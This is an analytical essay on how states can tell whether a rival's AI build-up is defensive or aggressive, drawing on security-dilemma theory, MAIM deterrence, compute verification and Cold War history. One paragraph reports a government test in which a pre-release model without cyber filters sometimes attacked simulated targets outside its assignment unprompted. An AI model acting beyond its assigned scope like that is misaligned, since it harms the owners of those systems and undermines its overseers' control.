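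Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary, replied to Madariaga's side that even without an exact line, practical people could see that some things fell clearly on one side. An observer can compare weapons by asking whether each is more useful for attack or for defence. Forts and fixed guns can't cross a border, so a state that relies mostly on them poses little threat to others. Weapons that depend on surprise are almost always offensive.

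Jervis also asks who would still need a weapon if the other side had none. Tanks had defensive uses in 1940, since French tanks could have stopped the German advance if used properly. But France would not have needed tanks if Germany had none, while Germany needed them to break through the French lines whether or not France had any. This is probably the most useful of his tests for AI, because it works for technologies that either side can use to attack or defend.

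Strategy can also reverse which weapons count as offensive and which as defensive. When two states deter each other with the threat of nuclear retaliation, a shield over one side's cities is threatening, because that side could strike without fear of a response. Missile-armed submarines are defensive here, since they can retaliate but are not the main means of finding and destroying other submarines. The ability to hunt submarines is threatening, so a state that wanted to reassure its rival could give it up, although Jervis concedes that the state might still want to do the research to find out whether its own submarines were safe.

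### Civilian or military, then defensive or offensive

An observer has to work out whether an AI system is for military use at all before asking whether that use is defensive, a difficulty that forts and tanks did not present.

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. It uses "distinguishability" to mean how easily observers can tell military from civilian uses, not attack from defence. A technology's size and shape help observers do this, as do how a state develops it and where the state deploys it. In the 1970s, observers could tell American and Soviet civilian rockets from military missiles, even though both relied on the same technology, because the rockets stood above ground at launch centres and the missiles sat in underground silos.

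Their other variable is integration, meaning how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. Integration makes inspections dangerous because an inspector who visits a shipyard to count battleships may also learn about other warships and commercial vessels. States negotiating a limit therefore need to share enough information for others to catch cheating, but not so much that they become easier to attack.

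Nuclear technology is hard to sort into civilian and military, but its uses are narrow, so states have been able to accept intrusive inspections. Warships are widely used but easy to identify as military, so states could rely on intelligence and limited access. Drones, cyber weapons and space systems are widely used and hard to sort into civilian and military. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone" and find that states failed to reach agreements on almost all the technologies in it. They don't claim that technology alone determines whether states reach an agreement.

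AI chips and general models look very much like dead-zone technologies by these criteria. So if Morland refuses to let inspectors into its data centres, Kestria should treat the refusal as only weak evidence of aggressive aims, because a security seeker would also have commercial and military secrets to protect there.

### What each layer of a build-up shows

A data centre is as immobile as a fort, but that doesn't make it defensive, because what it produces can travel anywhere over a network. Chips and buildings are a loose guide even to capability. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), imagines American analysts who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is actually preparing a national cloud computing service. Senior American officials arguably underestimated a Chinese developer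 in the same way, since they were surprised in January 2025 when DeepSeek released its R1 model, which had needed much less infrastructure than leading American models.

General models are harder still to classify, because one model can draft contracts, plan supply routes and write attack code. Tests of a public model give outsiders only a minimum estimate of what its developer can do. The model's refusals show how the developer wants the public to use it, but the developer may use a version that refuses less. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that AI "escapes easy counting", unlike planes or missiles, and that tests of it are imprecise. Two states could look at the same models and disagree about which state was ahead.

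If Morland keeps its best model secret, I would count that as slightly suspicious at most. By Jervis's test, a capability that depends on surprise points towards attack, but secrecy also protects a model from theft, which a security seeker has as much reason to fear as anyone.

An outsider's best evidence about a rival's cyber capability is an intrusion it has caught, but even that is weak evidence of whether the capability is defensive or offensive. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) points out that intelligence agencies and cyber commands routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it, even when the stakes are low. If Kestria finds Morland's agents in its data centres, it can't tell from that alone whether Morland's build-up is aggressive.

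Military integration gives observers more evidence, because the model becomes part of a weapon with a specific job. They may see exercises, deployments and published doctrine. A system that directs fixed air defences around Morland's own cities looks more defensive than one that searches the ocean for Kestria's submarines, at least if those submarines are Kestria's only deterrent. Rendall and colleagues report fears that AI could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make missile defence nearly perfect, although the political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to defeat such attempts. By Jervis's reasoning, these are the programmes to watch even if they would not work, because a state content with mutual deterrence could do without most of them.

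Evidence about whether an AI system is defensive or offensive may go out of date quickly. Turning a coastal gunboat into an ocean-going warship takes a shipyard, while the operator of a drone fleet may be able to give it a new task with a software update.

### A model that finds software flaws

Suppose Kestria builds a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. The model does the same work whether Kestria means to repair the flaws or to break in through them, so an observer can't tell much about Kestria's intentions just from knowing it has the model. The observer has to look at who gets access to the model and on what terms.

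Whether such a model helps attackers or defenders more depends partly on how good it is. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, object to expressing the offence-defence balance as a fixed ratio. If an attacker needs $3 million to beat a defender who has spent $1 million, a fixed ratio implies that $6 million would beat $2 million. But doubling a defender's spending can more than double its protection. Half a wall is nearly useless because the attacker can go round it, so a whole wall is worth far more than twice as much. They suggest that France's Maginot Line, which did not cover the Belgian border, might have held up better if both France and Germany had had twice the resources.

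"How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?" derives a general pattern from models of ground invasions and cyber-attacks. As both sides invest more, the attacker benefits first because it gets better at finding gaps in the defence, and the defender benefits later because it has closed those gaps. The paper suggests that the pattern may hold for defence against drone swarms but probably not for missile defence. War on the Rocks, an online magazine on military affairs, applies the idea to software. As both sides find more flaws, this at first mainly helps the attacker, who finds some that the defender missed.

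A simplified case shows how this works. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attacker and defender each have the same chance, p, of finding any one of them. The defender repairs whatever it finds. The attacker can then expect to have 100 × p × (1 − p) usable flaws:

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Flaws the attacker can use, on average |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 9 |
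| 99% | 1 |

Better tools hurt the defender until each side finds half the flaws, and help after that. Even then, they may not protect the defender much, because an attacker may need only one way in. When each side finds 99% of the flaws, the attacker still has a 63% chance of finding at least one it can use. The example also assumes that defenders repair flaws immediately and that no new software introduces more.

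Who has an AI model can matter as much as how good it is. If a program has 100 flaws, defenders fix those they find with a model that catches 90%, and attackers have a model that catches 30%, then attackers have 3 usable flaws on average. If the two sides swap models, attackers have 63.

An observer can therefore learn something about Kestria's motives from its choices about access. If Kestria uses the model to repair only its own government's networks, the observer learns little, since an aggressor would want that protection too. If it also tells software makers about flaws in programs that Morland runs, it loses some of its own ways into Morland's systems, which an aggressor would want to keep. A security seeker might also keep a few flaws secret for spying, so some secrecy would not be strong evidence of aggression.

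When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the public version refused advanced cyber requests. OpenAI said it would limit the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers and planned to expand access later. These terms favour defenders if the testers are mostly people who repair software. Outsiders can't tell from these terms what OpenAI does with the model internally, or whether a government has a separate arrangement. Before the United States entered the First World War, Woodrow Wilson wanted to arm merchant ships only with guns at the stern, so that they couldn't start a fight. A filter that makes a model refuse requests is also meant to prevent attacks, but its owner can remove it without outsiders noticing.

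The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examined a pre-release version of Astra without OpenAI's cyber filters. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that the model sometimes carried out simulated attacks on targets outside its assignment without being asked. This makes it harder to infer a country's intentions from its AI's behaviour. If Morland's AI agents break into a Kestrian company, Kestria can't assume that anybody in Morland ordered it.

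### Recognising an "aggressive bid"

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect that states will not wait to be sure of a rival's motives. They describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals respond to any state's "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance" with preventive sabotage. The sabotage could escalate from cyber-attacks on data centres to missile strikes. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens retaliation after an attack, MAIM would disable a project before it succeeded. The writers say that they are describing a situation that may soon exist and are not calling for attacks.

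To tell whether Morland was making such a bid, Kestria could look for the main sign given in *Superintelligence Strategy*, an "intelligence recursion". This means fully autonomous AI research and development, in which AI systems build their own successors. Hendrycks and Khoja say that disruption would clearly be warranted if a rival had a huge fleet of AIs doing this.

This red line identifies a dangerous activity, not an aggressive motive. A security seeker might start a recursion first because it expected Morland to start one. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say that most leading AI companies are planning for a recursion. "Aggressive" here therefore has to describe what a project could do to others, whatever its makers want.

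Critics doubt that a state could even recognise the activity. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, calls the red lines unclear and impossible to monitor. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argues that the lines were clearer with nuclear weapons and that each side could see more of what the other was doing. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, explains that a state might exploit this by adding computing power and enlarging its training runs in small steps, so that no single step seemed worth a war. A state can also automate research gradually, which makes it unclear when recursion begins.

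Arnold worries more about speed. A state could make a breakthrough too fast for its rival to confirm it. A rival that knew this might attack on weak evidence, and the other state could foresee that and consider attacking first. He also notes that the spying a state would need to watch a rival's project could help it copy the project.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give a recursion months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. If it turned out to be faster, states could agree on earlier red lines. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need precise red lines. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyber-attack with nuclear weapons without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Small acts of sabotage could show a rival where the line is before anyone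 does something worse.

Delaney accepts some of this, and observes that Russia is careful around NATO airspace without knowing exactly what would get a jet shot down. He still gives only about a 25% chance that MAIM would delay AI development by six months or more. He multiplies three guesses for a case where the United States leads and China is the saboteur: a 70% chance that China would expect a lone American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60% chance that it would then act, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down.

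The argument from ambiguity seems right about deterrence, because a vague threat may well make Morland more careful. But Kestria must still decide whether the data centre in its satellite photographs has crossed the line, and a wrong decision could start a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja also think a rival amply confirms its "belligerent intentions" if it protects its AI projects against sabotage while dismissing demands for transparency and negotiation, even after others have escalated. But a security seeker that has just heard threats of sabotage also has good reason to protect its data centres. Suppose it would do so with probability 0.6, and an aggressor with probability 0.9. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.5, so protection alone would raise Kestria's estimate that Morland is an aggressor from 30% to 39%. Refusing every reasonable offer to negotiate would raise it further.

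*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises the same difficulty about security. Weak security lets rivals see what a project is doing, which may reassure them, but good security keeps criminals and other states from stealing the model. A government that tightens security could be trying to hide its work from rivals or to prevent theft.

Threats of sabotage are ambiguous too. Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, call them "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this mistakes self-defence for aggression, because the coercive state is the one seeking total dominance. Each description could fit some states, since a state that has fallen behind might sabotage the leader because it fears for its survival, but the leader might also sabotage its rivals to stay ahead.

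### Checking what computing power is for

Better verification would help with many of these problems, and both supporters and critics of MAIM want it. Most current proposals start with chips, because they are physical and large AI projects need many of them.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips do and inspectors check it. The operator then has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few to hide a forbidden project. A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour. Suppose Morland's data centres supply 100 million chip-hours a year and a forbidden training run needs 5 million. Morland must account for more than 95% of the total. If better algorithms halve what the run needs, Morland must account for more than 97.5%, so the task gets harder as AI research advances.

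Inspectors could check the register by rerunning part of the declared work, but they would need computers that both sides trust, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls a "tall order". Special hardware might compare a chip's memory with the declared work without revealing secrets, easing the problem that Vaynman and Volpe identify with inspections. Overall, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* judges that verifying how a data centre uses its chips "appears difficult". A determined cheat could fool many of the methods, and developers may learn to spread training across many sites.

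*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes several cruder methods. Measurements of electricity use may show whether a data centre is developing AI or running finished systems. Cameras could help reveal tampering with chips. Inspectors could compare a building with its plans to look for hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear sites. Whistleblowers and records of who has held each chip could still help if a state split its AI development among small clusters.

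*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the connection between a whole computer cluster and the outside world instead of monitoring individual chips. This traffic would give inspectors raw evidence of how the operator used the cluster, but they would need other methods to interpret it. The paper's premise is that computing power is much more dual-use than the materials for nuclear weapons. An inspector who finds highly enriched uranium can rule out many more possible uses than one who finds chips.

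Even perfect verification would show only what Morland's chips had done, not why. But an agreement can help distinguish a defensive build-up from an aggressive one when the technology is the same. If Kestria and Morland both promise to stay below a certain size of training run, and each can check the other, a large secret run stands out more than it would have without the agreement. Morland might still have cheated out of fear that Kestria was cheating, so the better Morland can check on Kestria, the more a breach by Morland would reveal about its intent.

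## Inferring motives from fears, conflicts of interest and disputes

Kestria's analysts have counted Morland's chips and tried to work out what they are for, and they still don't know why Morland is building. They can also look at the relationship between the two states. An indirect argument for a defensive reading starts there:

1. Each side fears the other.
2. If neither feared the other, no conflict of interest between them would remain.
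3. Their disputes grew out of the arming and did not come before it.
4. So both sides are building to protect themselves.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about conflicts of interest. If Morland wants nothing that it could take from Kestria or impose on it, it can't use superior AI to gain anything from Kestria, and fear is enough to explain why it builds. The timing of the disputes is evidence for that claim. A dispute that began before anyone built a data centre can't have been caused by data centres, and it suggests that the two states already had something to fight over.

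### Checking the premises

Public statements of fear are weak evidence, because greedy governments make them too. Private records are better, because officials writing to one another have less reason to pretend. *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* (Jervis 2001) describes what these records should show if both sides are security seekers. Leaders on each side would worry mostly about defence and deeply regret the rivalry. They would be open to easing it, but would fear that the rival would mistake reasonableness for weakness. They would pass up chances to expand unless they thought their safety depended on it, but would expect the rival to take such chances.

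An aggressor's papers could match part of this list, since aggressors also get frightened. They are less likely to contain regret about the contest or a decision to pass up an easy gain. Governments usually release such papers decades too late to be useful.

To look for conflicts of interest, the analysts can list what Morland claims, whether territory, changes to treaties, a higher rank among states or a say in other governments' policies. For each item, they ask whether Morland would still want it if Kestria could not hurt it. Morland might no longer want a naval base beside a shipping lane, but it would still want an island that its schoolbooks describe as stolen.

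Morland's treatment of other countries can help show whether it is acting out of fear. If it bullies small neighbours that could never threaten it, fear is a poor explanation, unless those neighbours might let Kestria use their territory. *The security dilemma and ethnic conflict* (Tang, 2010) lists looking at how a state treats other countries as one of two basic ways to read its present intentions. The other is to offer reassurance and watch the reaction.

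Analysts establish timing by dating the start of each dispute and each large step in the build-up. They then look at what each dispute is about, since some, such as those over inspections, spying or the supply of chips, are about the build-up itself. The dispute between the United States and China over Taiwan is decades older than the AI race, while American export controls on chips are part of the race.

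### Fear set against conflict of interest

Putting the findings on fear and on conflict together gives four cases:

| | Little conflict of interest | Serious conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|
| **High fear** | Safety: the build-up is probably defensive | Undetermined: safety, gain or both would explain it |
| **Low fear** | Neither: look for commerce, prestige or politics at home | Gain: the build-up is probably aggressive |

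A state may build up its capabilities even when it has little to fear or gain from its rival. Jervis describes a school of thought that traces the Cold War to politics inside each superpower, such as party conflict in Washington and power struggles in the Politburo, the Soviet leadership's top committee. On this account, leaders worried more about their own positions than about their countries' safety. An AI programme could likewise grow largely because a ministry wants a bigger budget.

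The analysts learn little about Morland's motives if they find both high fear and serious conflict. They began with a 30% chance that Morland is an aggressor. Suppose they think this combination would appear with probability 0.45 if a state that builds is an aggressor, and 0.35 if it is a security seeker. The likelihood ratio is about 1.3, so their estimate rises only to 36%. If the probabilities for serious conflict with little fear were 0.4 for an aggressor and 0.05 for a security seeker, finding it would raise the estimate to 77%. If those for high fear with little conflict were 0.1 and 0.45, finding it would lower the estimate to 9%.

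More evidence of the same kind won't help much. Morland may both fear Kestria's AI and want Kestria's islands, and its own leaders may not know whether they would keep building up their AI if one of those reasons disappeared. Observers would have to see how Morland behaves when it feels safe, which they can't do while it is afraid.

A state may also have a conflict of interest with another without being willing to fight over it. Jervis thinks almost every state would improve its position at others' expense if it could do so with little loss or risk. He calls a state aggressive only if it would also make strenuous and dangerous efforts to expand, as Nazi Germany did when it risked its own survival. Morland's claim to an island is therefore stronger evidence of aggression if Morland has already accepted losses to press it.

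AI could weaken this safeguard. A decisive strategic advantage would let a state expand with little loss or risk, so even if Morland would never go to war for the island, it might take it once Kestria could no longer resist. Its past restraint would then be weak evidence of what it would do with a large lead.

### Fear as a pretext

Leaders can use fear as an excuse, sometimes mainly for an audience at home. Jervis argues that Stalin needed foreign enemies to justify his role as supreme leader and the Communist Party's control of Soviet life, so a friendlier world would have threatened him. Some writers hold that Harry Truman also exaggerated the Soviet threat, because he had to persuade the American public that a wartime ally was no longer an ally. Truman's fear was probably real, but if these writers are right, his speeches were a poor measure of it.

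A state that sincerely fears a rival may still have aggressive aims, so it helps to ask what the state is afraid of. According to Jervis, Soviet leaders feared the West in the sense that they worried it would block their moves. If Morland's cabinet papers are full of worry about Kestria's AI, it matters a great deal whether the ministers fear that Kestria will attack them or only that it will block their plans.

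### Expanding in order to feel safe

A state that wants only safety may still try to expand. Japan expanded into China and South-East Asia before the Second World War partly because it needed reliable wartime supplies. Jervis notes that this motive would have disappeared if an international authority could have guaranteed access to them. He also quotes a minister of Catherine the Great who believed that "that which stops growing begins to rot". Metternich, who ran Austria's foreign policy after the Napoleonic Wars, claimed a right to supervise the governments of the Italian states on the grounds that their mistakes might disturb Austria.

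Taliaferro argues in *Security Seeking under Anarchy* that states often expand because their leaders mistakenly believe that only aggression will protect them. A government that believes this might seize a supplier of AI chips or demand a veto over its neighbours' AI research.

All of these states would appear on the right-hand side of the table, with serious disputes over territory or influence, even though they were at least partly seeking safety. Tang rejects the idea of "defensive expansion" altogether. He sees expansion as a sign of malign intentions whatever the reason for it, and thinks that calling it defensive blurs the difference between malign and benign states.

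His objection is strong for a government deciding how to defend itself, since an invasion does the same damage whatever its motive. But Kestria may also want to know whether Morland would stop building if it felt safe, which depends on Morland's motive.

Whether Morland's motives are defensive matters less if nothing could make it feel safe. Henry Kissinger thought revolutionary governments were disruptive mainly because they were so insecure that no one could reassure them. Jervis warns that conciliating such a state would do no more good than conciliating an aggressor, even if its motives were defensive.

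### Disputes that the rivalry creates

The test of timing can go wrong in both directions. Jervis observes that as a state's power grows, its responsibilities and commitments usually grow too, so it needs still more power to meet them. It acquires a stake in controversies that have little to do with its core values. Backing down is also hard, because a retreat that would seem normal for a small state looks like weakness in a large one. Such a dispute starts after the build-up, as the indirect argument requires, but it may have become a real conflict of interest by the time the analysts examine it.

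An old dispute can also come from fear. Perhaps Morland first claimed a border province thirty years ago because Kestrian tanks might invade through it. The claim is older than either side's data centres, but Morland might drop it if the tanks went away.

Rivalry can change what people want. Tang considers it entirely possible that, during the break-up of Yugoslavia, the rhetoric and behaviour of the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević turned the Croatian leader Franjo Tudjman into an aggressor. Tang still insists that Tudjman was an aggressor. So even with a perfect history of how Kestria and Morland fell out, the analysts might not be able to tell what Morland wants now.

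### Whether the argument assumes its conclusion

Judging that two states have compatible goals requires a view of what each state wants. A sceptic in Kestria could fairly ask why analysts who already know Morland's goals that well need to infer its motives indirectly.

Defenders of the argument can reply that interests are steadier than plans and easier to observe. Morland's cabinet can change its war plans over a weekend and will try to keep them secret. Its coastline, its dependence on imported fuel and the claims it has repeated for fifty years change slowly, and anyone can look them up. An analyst can use these facts to judge how far the two states' interests clash without looking at the build-up, so it is not circular to then use that judgment to interpret the build-up.

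The reply works better for territory than for status or ideology, because an analyst can see on a map who holds an island but not how much deference Morland's leaders think their country deserves. AI may also create new interests. No government has a fifty-year record of claims about who should control superintelligence, so an analyst who relied on old claims could miss an important new one.

### When a rivalry counts as a security dilemma

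Writers sometimes use "security dilemma" for any rivalry that keeps getting worse. Tang thinks this loose use has misled many of them, and he set out stricter criteria in a 2009 article. The two sides must live under anarchy, meaning no authority stands above them. They must be afraid and unsure of each other's intentions. They must be accumulating power, with results that neither intended and that partly defeat its purpose. Neither may have malign intentions, by which he means seeking power by deliberately threatening others.

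These criteria distinguish a security dilemma from a spiral. Tang calls the steady deterioration of relations between the United States and the Soviet Union from about 1944 to 1948 a classic spiral, but he denies that it was a security dilemma because he regards the Soviet Union under Stalin as a malign state. If he is right, a spiral can include an aggressor, so showing that every step by Morland responded to a step by Kestria can't establish that the build-up is defensive.

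The criteria also cover states that only believe their security interests clash. Such a case is a classic security dilemma if the belief is mistaken and neither side is malign, but not if the leaders on one side really hate the other.

An observer can't use this to detect motives, because applying it requires already knowing whether either side is malign. But it keeps analysts from treating fear or tit-for-tat arming as proof of innocence. It's also unclear how far it applies to AI companies, because they have a government above them. They would meet the condition of anarchy only where that government makes no rules for AI or can't enforce them.

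### The Anglo-German naval race

Germany began building a large battle fleet in 1898, and Britain responded by building more ships. The British objected that the German fleet could only be an offensive weapon aimed at them. Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, argued to King Edward VII that the two fleets were not alike, because a superior German fleet would make it possible for the German army to conquer Britain, while even a complete British naval victory would bring Britain no nearer to Berlin.

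Jervis calls the British position half correct. The German fleet was indeed meant for use against Britain, but the British often overlooked how much their own navy threatened German colonies and trade. Both sides therefore had something to fear, though Britain had more, because it could lose its independence if it was defeated at sea.

It is harder to say what would have remained without the fear. Many Germans believed that their country faced a choice of "world power or decline". That belief is nearly useless as evidence of motive, because it is both an ambition and a fear. A German who wanted colonies for glory could support the same battleships as one who thought a country could not survive without colonies.

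Some of the disputes between Britain and Germany had causes other than the naval race, though the race probably made them more dangerous. In January 1896, two years before Germany's first navy law, Kaiser Wilhelm II infuriated the British public by congratulating the president of the Transvaal on defeating a raid from British territory. The crises over Morocco in 1905 and 1911 came during the race, but they were about French expansion in Africa.

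So the case falls in the undetermined cell, with high fear and serious conflict. In 1912 the British war minister, Lord Haldane, went to Berlin to explore a bargain to end the race. The Germans wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a continental war, and Britain would not go that far. The talks did not resolve the ambiguity, because Germany would have valued such a promise whether it feared France and Russia or meant to defeat them.

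The race also shows how two states could fail to reach a settlement even if each wanted only safety. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Britain felt safe only with at least twice as many battleships as Germany, and Germany felt safe only with at least two-thirds as many as Britain. No pair of fleets would satisfy both. Jervis calls this a "deep" security dilemma. Both sides would give up the chance to expand in return for security, but technology, shifting power or their own idea of what security requires prevents such a settlement.

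Better information could resolve a security dilemma that rests on mistrust, but not a deep one, such as when two governments each feel safe only if their own AI is the best. In that case, the indirect argument would correctly identify both build-ups as defensive, but knowing this would do little to stop them.

### The Cold War

Historians have much better records for the Cold War, but each side's motives are still not simple to determine. Jervis, in *Psychology and Security*, says his answer to whether each side's search for security drove the Cold War has changed over the years. In 2001 it was mostly no. Gavin, in *Introduction: The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, remembers being so surprised that he asked Jervis what would count as a security dilemma if the Cold War didn't.

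Jervis turned to the archives because behaviour alone could not show whether a state's motives were defensive or aggressive. If it could, governments would recognise when they were in a security dilemma and would try to cope with it.

He concludes that the two superpowers had different attitudes to the status quo. The United States had most of what it wanted and would gladly have kept the world as it was in 1945. Soviet leaders believed that history was moving towards communism and that they had a duty to help it along. In a memorandum that the Politburo adopted in 1967, the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, wrote that the American attempt to stop communism from spreading around the world was bound to fail. Soviet leaders expected and looked for further gains, but would not risk what they already had to get them.

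On this account, the United States often acted aggressively for essentially defensive reasons. A 1948 policy statement set the aim of reducing Soviet power and influence until they no longer threatened other countries. Officials believed that if one country fell to communism its neighbours might follow, and that they had to keep proving their resolve. They therefore pushed Soviet influence back wherever they could do so easily. Jervis writes that it was "fear that motivated the United States to seek gains". Soviet leaders would have found it very hard to distinguish this fear from greed.

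The order of events also counts against a simple story of mutual fear. Stalin put pressure on Turkey and northern Iran soon after the Second World War, several years before the Soviet Union had an atomic bomb. Each move had a possible innocent explanation. He may have wanted only the Iranian oilfields, which the Western powers wanted too, or the old tsarist border with Turkey. But Jervis thinks that success would probably have led to further gains and that Stalin almost certainly realized this. Stalin did pass up some opportunities, most obviously in Greece, but mainly where he expected a strong Western response.

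The Soviet Union never kept up good relations with any country outside its control, with the possible exceptions of Cuba and India. Jervis takes this as a sign that a more conciliatory United States would not have fared much better.

Historians used newly opened archives to correct some inferences that had seemed safe. In 1950 Western leaders took North Korea's attack on the South as evidence that Stalin would run high risks to expand. It now seems clear that he was willing to gain from a war but approved the attack only because he thought the United States would not resist. Historians have also found no serious Soviet plan for an unprovoked attack on Western Europe.

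Jervis points out that whether a move looks defensive or offensive depends on which link in the chain of means and ends an observer examines. The missiles that Nikita Khrushchev sent to Cuba in 1962 look defensive if he wanted to protect Cuba and the Soviet Union from an American attack. Later research suggested that he also wanted them in order to put pressure on West Berlin, which looks offensive. But he seems to have cared about Berlin because he wanted to prop up East Germany and keep nuclear weapons out of West German hands, which looks defensive again. The same problem would arise if Morland built a model to break into Kestria's networks in order to find out whether Kestria was planning an attack.

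Even frank private remarks leave motives partly unclear. In 1957 Khrushchev told a closed party meeting that Stalin's policy had been a stupidity that drove Turkey and Iran towards the Americans and the British. He did not say whether the Soviet Union should have wanted less or only pursued the same aims less clumsily. Soviet papers also can't disprove claims about American motives, and a complete archive might still not show how Moscow would have responded to a concession that Washington never offered.

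Jervis concludes that the Cold War was rooted in a clash between social systems. But he thinks the arms competition may have been a security dilemma, at least after the mid-1960s, when the Soviet Union could be confident that it could retaliate against a nuclear attack. Leaders on both sides dreaded being inferior, and the evidence suggests they did not seek superiority in order to extract concessions.

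The Soviet Union kept an army in Europe that was larger than it needed and organised for attack, although its leaders apparently never seriously considered an unprovoked offensive, at least after 1950. Western leaders assumed that Soviet intentions were offensive, with help from analysts who, Lebow and Stein complain, misused Soviet military writings as proof. The United States then built larger and more varied nuclear forces, which were bound to threaten the Soviet Union.

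This is a problem for the indirect argument, which infers the motive for a build-up from the overall relationship between the two states. The superpowers had a real conflict of interest, but much of their arming was defensive. If Kestria's analysts discover a serious dispute with Morland, they can't conclude from it that Morland built its data centres to win that dispute.

Fear did not always make things worse. During the Cuban missile crisis, each side pressed the other less hard than it could have. John F. Kennedy secretly promised to withdraw American missiles from Turkey, which in retrospect was probably unnecessary. So a state's fear can be genuine even if it has not led to the escalation the spiral model predicts.

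Politics may also bias observers towards one answer. Jervis notes that the security dilemma is an attractive explanation because it blames nobody and can help former enemies to reconcile. Hardly anyone defends the view that both superpowers were out to expand, which he attributes to politics and psychology, since people dislike a story without a sympathetic side. An analyst who asks only which of two rivals is the aggressor overlooks the possibilities that both are or that neither is.

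### Arms races and war

Political scientists have also compared large numbers of disputes to see whether arms races tend to end in war. Michael Wallace's study of 1979 covered 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965:

| | Disputes | Ended in war |
|---|---|---|
| After an arms race | 28 | 23 (82%) |
| Without an arms race | 71 | 3 (4%) |

The gap is very large, but other researchers soon questioned how Wallace had coded the cases. He counted pairs of states, so a single world war counted as many cases. His index of arms racing combined the two sides' rates of growth, so a very fast build-up by one side could count as a race even if the other side had done little.

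In a 1983 study, Paul Diehl merged the overlapping cases and required both sides to have built up quickly. With these changes, only 3 of the 12 disputes that followed a mutual build-up ended in war, and 10 of the 13 wars in his data did not follow a mutual build-up. Susan Sample re-examined the question in 1997 and concluded that mutual build-ups did make escalation more likely.

Studies that begin with disputes leave out any arms race that never led to one. To avoid this, a 2005 study by Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison began with long-standing rivalries and identified the arms races within them. They found that arms races were associated with a higher chance of both disputes and wars. The link probably exists, but its size depends heavily on what a researcher counts as an arms race and as a separate dispute.

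None of this shows why the states armed. Suppose that 20 of 100 rivalries include an aggressor, and that all 20 become arms races and 10 end in war. The other 80 are between security seekers, and 20 of them become arms races but none ends in war. A researcher would count 40 races, 10 of which ended in war, and 60 rivalries with neither a race nor a war. The figures would be the same if all 100 rivalries were between security seekers, 40 became races out of fear, and 10 of those races ended in war, even though greed caused every war in the first case and fear caused every war in the second.

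Tang argues that a genuine security dilemma generally does not lead to war. If Tang is right, the first of these worlds is closer to the truth, and a war at the end of a race would be evidence of malign intentions. The statistics can't confirm this, because they cover military spending and fighting, not motives. Military spending would also be a poor measure of an AI race, since private companies pay for much of the computing power.

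## Reading intentions from documents, leaders and intelligence

Kestria's analysts could skip much of this inference if they could read Morland's cabinet papers or overhear its ministers. Governments sometimes get such evidence, but they can still misread it.

### Papers, speeches, intercepts and meetings

Internal papers are usually more candid than public statements, but officials also write them to win arguments. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) quotes memoranda that Zbigniew Brzezinski, the American national security adviser, sent to President Jimmy Carter in 1978 and 1979. Brzezinski argued that the Soviet Union was following a "grand design" for expansion and pressed for a tougher policy. Carter was still rejecting this advice, but a Soviet spy who copied the memoranda might have concluded that the United States had chosen confrontation. An analyst who obtains one paper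 from Morland therefore needs to know whom its author wanted to persuade and whether he succeeded. The same is true of internal emails from AI companies.

Speeches and published doctrine are easier to get, and they can be surprisingly frank, because a leader who wants his own people to prepare for war has to tell them something of his plans. By mid-1934 Sir Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the British Foreign Office, had concluded that Hitler was determined to overturn the existing order in Eastern Europe, and soon. He based this on Germany's past actions, Hitler's own writings and daily German speeches, broadcasts and teaching. Most British decision-makers preferred to believe other statements by Hitler, in which he gave assurances that he had no territorial ambitions in the West apart from the Rhineland.

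Reading more texts doesn't remove the need to interpret them. *What Does China Want?* (Kang, Wong and Chan, 2025) uses 12,000 articles and hundreds of speeches by Xi Jinping to study three Chinese phrases, including "struggle" and "no intention to replace the United States". It concludes that China is a status quo power concerned mainly with the stability of its regime. In *Correspondence* (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues, 2026), a set of letters in reply, Andrea Ghiselli and Todd Hall object that Beijing usually uses euphemisms when it verbally attacks the United States, so counting mentions of "the United States" would miss those attacks. Another objection in the letters is that China has acted faster and accepted more risk as its capabilities have grown, so consistent language would not prove that its behaviour had stayed the same.

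An intercepted conversation is better evidence than a speech, since the speakers don't expect the rival to hear it. But intelligence tends to be incomplete. In 1979, reports of a Soviet combat brigade in Cuba caused panic in Washington because officials assumed it had just arrived. The panic subsided when they realised the brigade had been there since 1962. Kestria could make the same mistake after discovering a secret data centre. Leaks can also mislead, because the leaker chooses what to release.

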